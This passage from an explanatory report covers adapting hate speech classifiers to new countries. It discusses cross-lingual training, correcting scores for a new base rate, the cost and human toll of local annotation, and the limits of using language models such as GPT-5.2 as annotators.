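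Later studies mostly found the same. Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, tested natural language inference as another way to make use of a small number of labels. They found that training on English first was hard to beat, unless the English data came from a poorly matched domain. *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval* (2025) describes a method that takes each labelled local post, finds the most similar posts in a pool of about 266,000, mostly in other languages, and adds them to the training data. With 20 local posts in Italian, adding 200 others raised macro-F1 from 54 to 67, but with 2,000 local posts the gain was only two points. Adding too many posts could make the results worse, as when adding 20,000 to 2,000 Turkish posts lowered the score from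 89 to 77.

All these local datasets contained far more hate than an ordinary feed. In the 2022 experiments, between 12% and 42% of the posts were hateful, so 200 random posts included at least two dozen hateful examples. In a feed where 0.3% of posts are hateful, 200 random posts would probably include one or none. A developer therefore has to search for training posts that are likely to be hateful, for example with keywords or an existing classifier, and keep a separate random sample for testing.

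A model trained on posts that were all found in the same way may miss other kinds of hate speech. The Arabic dataset came from a search for keywords about hatred between Islamic sects. After training on English and then 2,000 of these posts, one model scored 0.70 on other posts from the same dataset but 0.26 on the Arabic version of HateCheck, where labelling everything harmless scores 0.23. HateCheck's much higher share of hateful cases explains part of this gap. But more local data made the model worse on HateCheck, so Röttger and colleagues recommend labelling in small batches, finding posts in different ways, and never relying on a single test set.

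Training a model on posts from a new country can also make it less accurate in the original one. After Ren and colleagues trained their English model on 500 Arabic posts, its score on Arabic rose from 0.254 to 0.684, but its score on OLID fell from 0.795 to 0.655. Training on 500 of MLMA's English posts reduced the OLID score to an average of 0.435 across three runs, which ranged from 0.248 to 0.686. When they trained on more data from all three languages and included some OLID posts, the OLID score fell by only three to four points. A company could also keep using the old model in the original country.

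### Correcting scores for a new base rate

If the country differs from the training data only in how common hate is, the model doesn't need retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, show how to correct its scores. Let p be the original score, π₀ the base rate in the training data and π₁ the base rate in the new country. The corrected score is

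p′ = p(π₁/π₀) / [p(π₁/π₀) + (1 − p)(1 − π₁)/(1 − π₀)]

Suppose half of the training posts were hateful and 0.3% of the forum's posts are. A post with a score of 0.9 then has a corrected score of

0.9 × 0.006 / (0.9 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 1.994) ≈ 0.026

so its chance of being hateful is under 3%. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.23. To flag posts with at least a 10% chance of being hateful, the forum would have to set its threshold on the original scores at about 0.974.

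The correction doesn't change the order of the posts, so it can't improve AUC or average precision. It also requires the original scores to be accurate probabilities. If a classifier gives 0.99 to posts that have a 95% chance of being hateful in the source context, its scores will still be misleading after the correction.

Saerens and colleagues give a procedure for estimating an unknown base rate from unlabelled data. It starts with the old base rate as its estimate, corrects all the scores for that estimate, takes their average as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In a test on artificial data, a model trained with a base rate of 50% estimated a true rate of 20% as 21.4%, and a true rate of 10% as 14.7%. An error of several percentage points would make the method useless for hate speech with a base rate of 0.3%.

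The formula assumes that hateful posts look the same in both countries and that harmless posts do too, which is often false. Suppose the classifier has a recall of 80% in both countries, but its false positive rate rises from 2% to 3% because the new country has harmless words that look like slurs. If the true base rate is 0.3%, the classifier flags 3.23% of posts. Someone who assumed the old error rates would calculate a base rate of (0.0323 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.6%, which is about five times the true figure.

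*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tested several methods for estimating base rates and found that all of them did markedly worse when the texts within each class also changed. Garg and colleagues are more optimistic about correcting for the base rate. They combined changes in the base rate with changes within classes in 560 pairs of source and target data, including comments labelled for toxicity. Balancing the classes during training and then adjusting the scores to an estimated base rate often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the base rate had changed a lot, and did almost no harm when it hadn't. The correction produced these gains when added to methods that adapt the model to unlabelled target data.

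### The cost of local labels

Labelling 20,000 posts three times each takes 600 hours at the rate of 100 an hour that Tonneau and colleagues assumed. At the £9 an hour that Hakimi and colleagues paid, the wages come to £5,400, excluding fees and the time spent training annotators. A large platform can afford this for every country, but a local news site may not be able to afford it once. The test can cost far more than the training data, because 200 labelled posts may be enough to improve a model but too few to measure its recall.

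Reading hateful posts can also harm annotators. Weighted sampling saves money but exposes them to more hate. In the forum's example, they would read 165 hateful posts instead of about 55. Hakimi and colleagues warned annotators about the content in advance, let them stop at any time and paid them the same however fast they worked. Labelling in small batches also helps, because a team can stop when further labels no longer improve the model.

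For some languages, finding annotators is harder than paying them. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026), the first open labelled corpus for detecting hate speech in mixed Wolof text contains 3,510 tweets. At a base rate of 0.3%, a random sample of that size would contain about ten hateful posts. When few annotators are available, the same people may label both the training and test data, and the test then can't reveal misunderstandings they share.

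Having a large population doesn't guarantee that a country will provide a suitable panel. The six people who judged hostility to immigrants for Hakimi and colleagues all lived in Germany, and most were white.

### Language models as annotators

Language models cost much less and can't be harmed in this way by what they read. To compare them with human annotators, Hakimi and colleagues trained four small German or multilingual encoders on labels from each source and tested them all against human labels. The table shows the encoders' macro-F1 when trained on labels from people and from GPT-5.2.

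| Training labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

When trained on equal numbers of labels, three of the encoders did about as well with GPT-5.2's labels as with human ones, and the fourth did better with GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 was also cheap enough to label the whole collection, which improved three of the four encoders. The comparison with human labels slightly favours GPT-5.2, because each human training label came from one person and a majority vote of three would have been less noisy.

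The result also depended on the prompt. GPT-5.2 labeled 30% of comments as hostile when asked a single question about whether a comment was hostile to immigrants. When Hakimi and colleagues asked first whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively, the share fell to 22%. People had also agreed poorly when given a single question.

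Even with two questions, the annotators confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 labeled hostile. Both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, the other model in the study, flagged comments about border control far more often than people did. Classifiers trained on either model's labels were also more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. With GPT-5.2's labels, 11% to 30% of errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to moderators would therefore catch fewer of these errors.

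These models perform well in German. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) found less consistent benefits from automatic labelling. Adding about 46,000 web texts labelled by Qwen2.5-14B to a BERT model's training data raised its macro-F1 from 75 to 83 in English but lowered it from 68 to 65 in German and from 72 to 71 in Vietnamese. Labels from a combination of four models raised the average score of a one-billion-parameter language model by about 11 points, but raised that of a 14-billion-parameter model by less than one. More than 97% of the labelled texts were neutral, so even a huge automatically labelled collection can contain few examples of hate.

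These experiments concern training data. Using a language model to label the test set is much riskier. Suppose a random sample of 20,000 posts contains 60 hateful ones. If the language model wrongly labels 1% of the harmless posts as hateful, it will add about 200 false positives. Measured recall would then mostly reflect how often the classifier repeats the language model's mistakes. The two may well make the same mistakes, especially if one was trained on the other's labels.

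Testing also requires measuring how often people from the country agree with each other on labels. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, a study of 17 language models, measured this by having 55 people from diverse backgrounds label a set of sensitive examples. A model that agrees with people on 78% of such examples is doing well if they agree with each other on 80%, but poorly if they agree on 95%.

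A language model can still make the test cheaper without supplying the labels. The forum could use the model to score all million posts, divide them into bands by score, and ask local people to label a sample from each band. If the model gives low scores to posts containing a local slur, the people labeling the lowest band can still find them.
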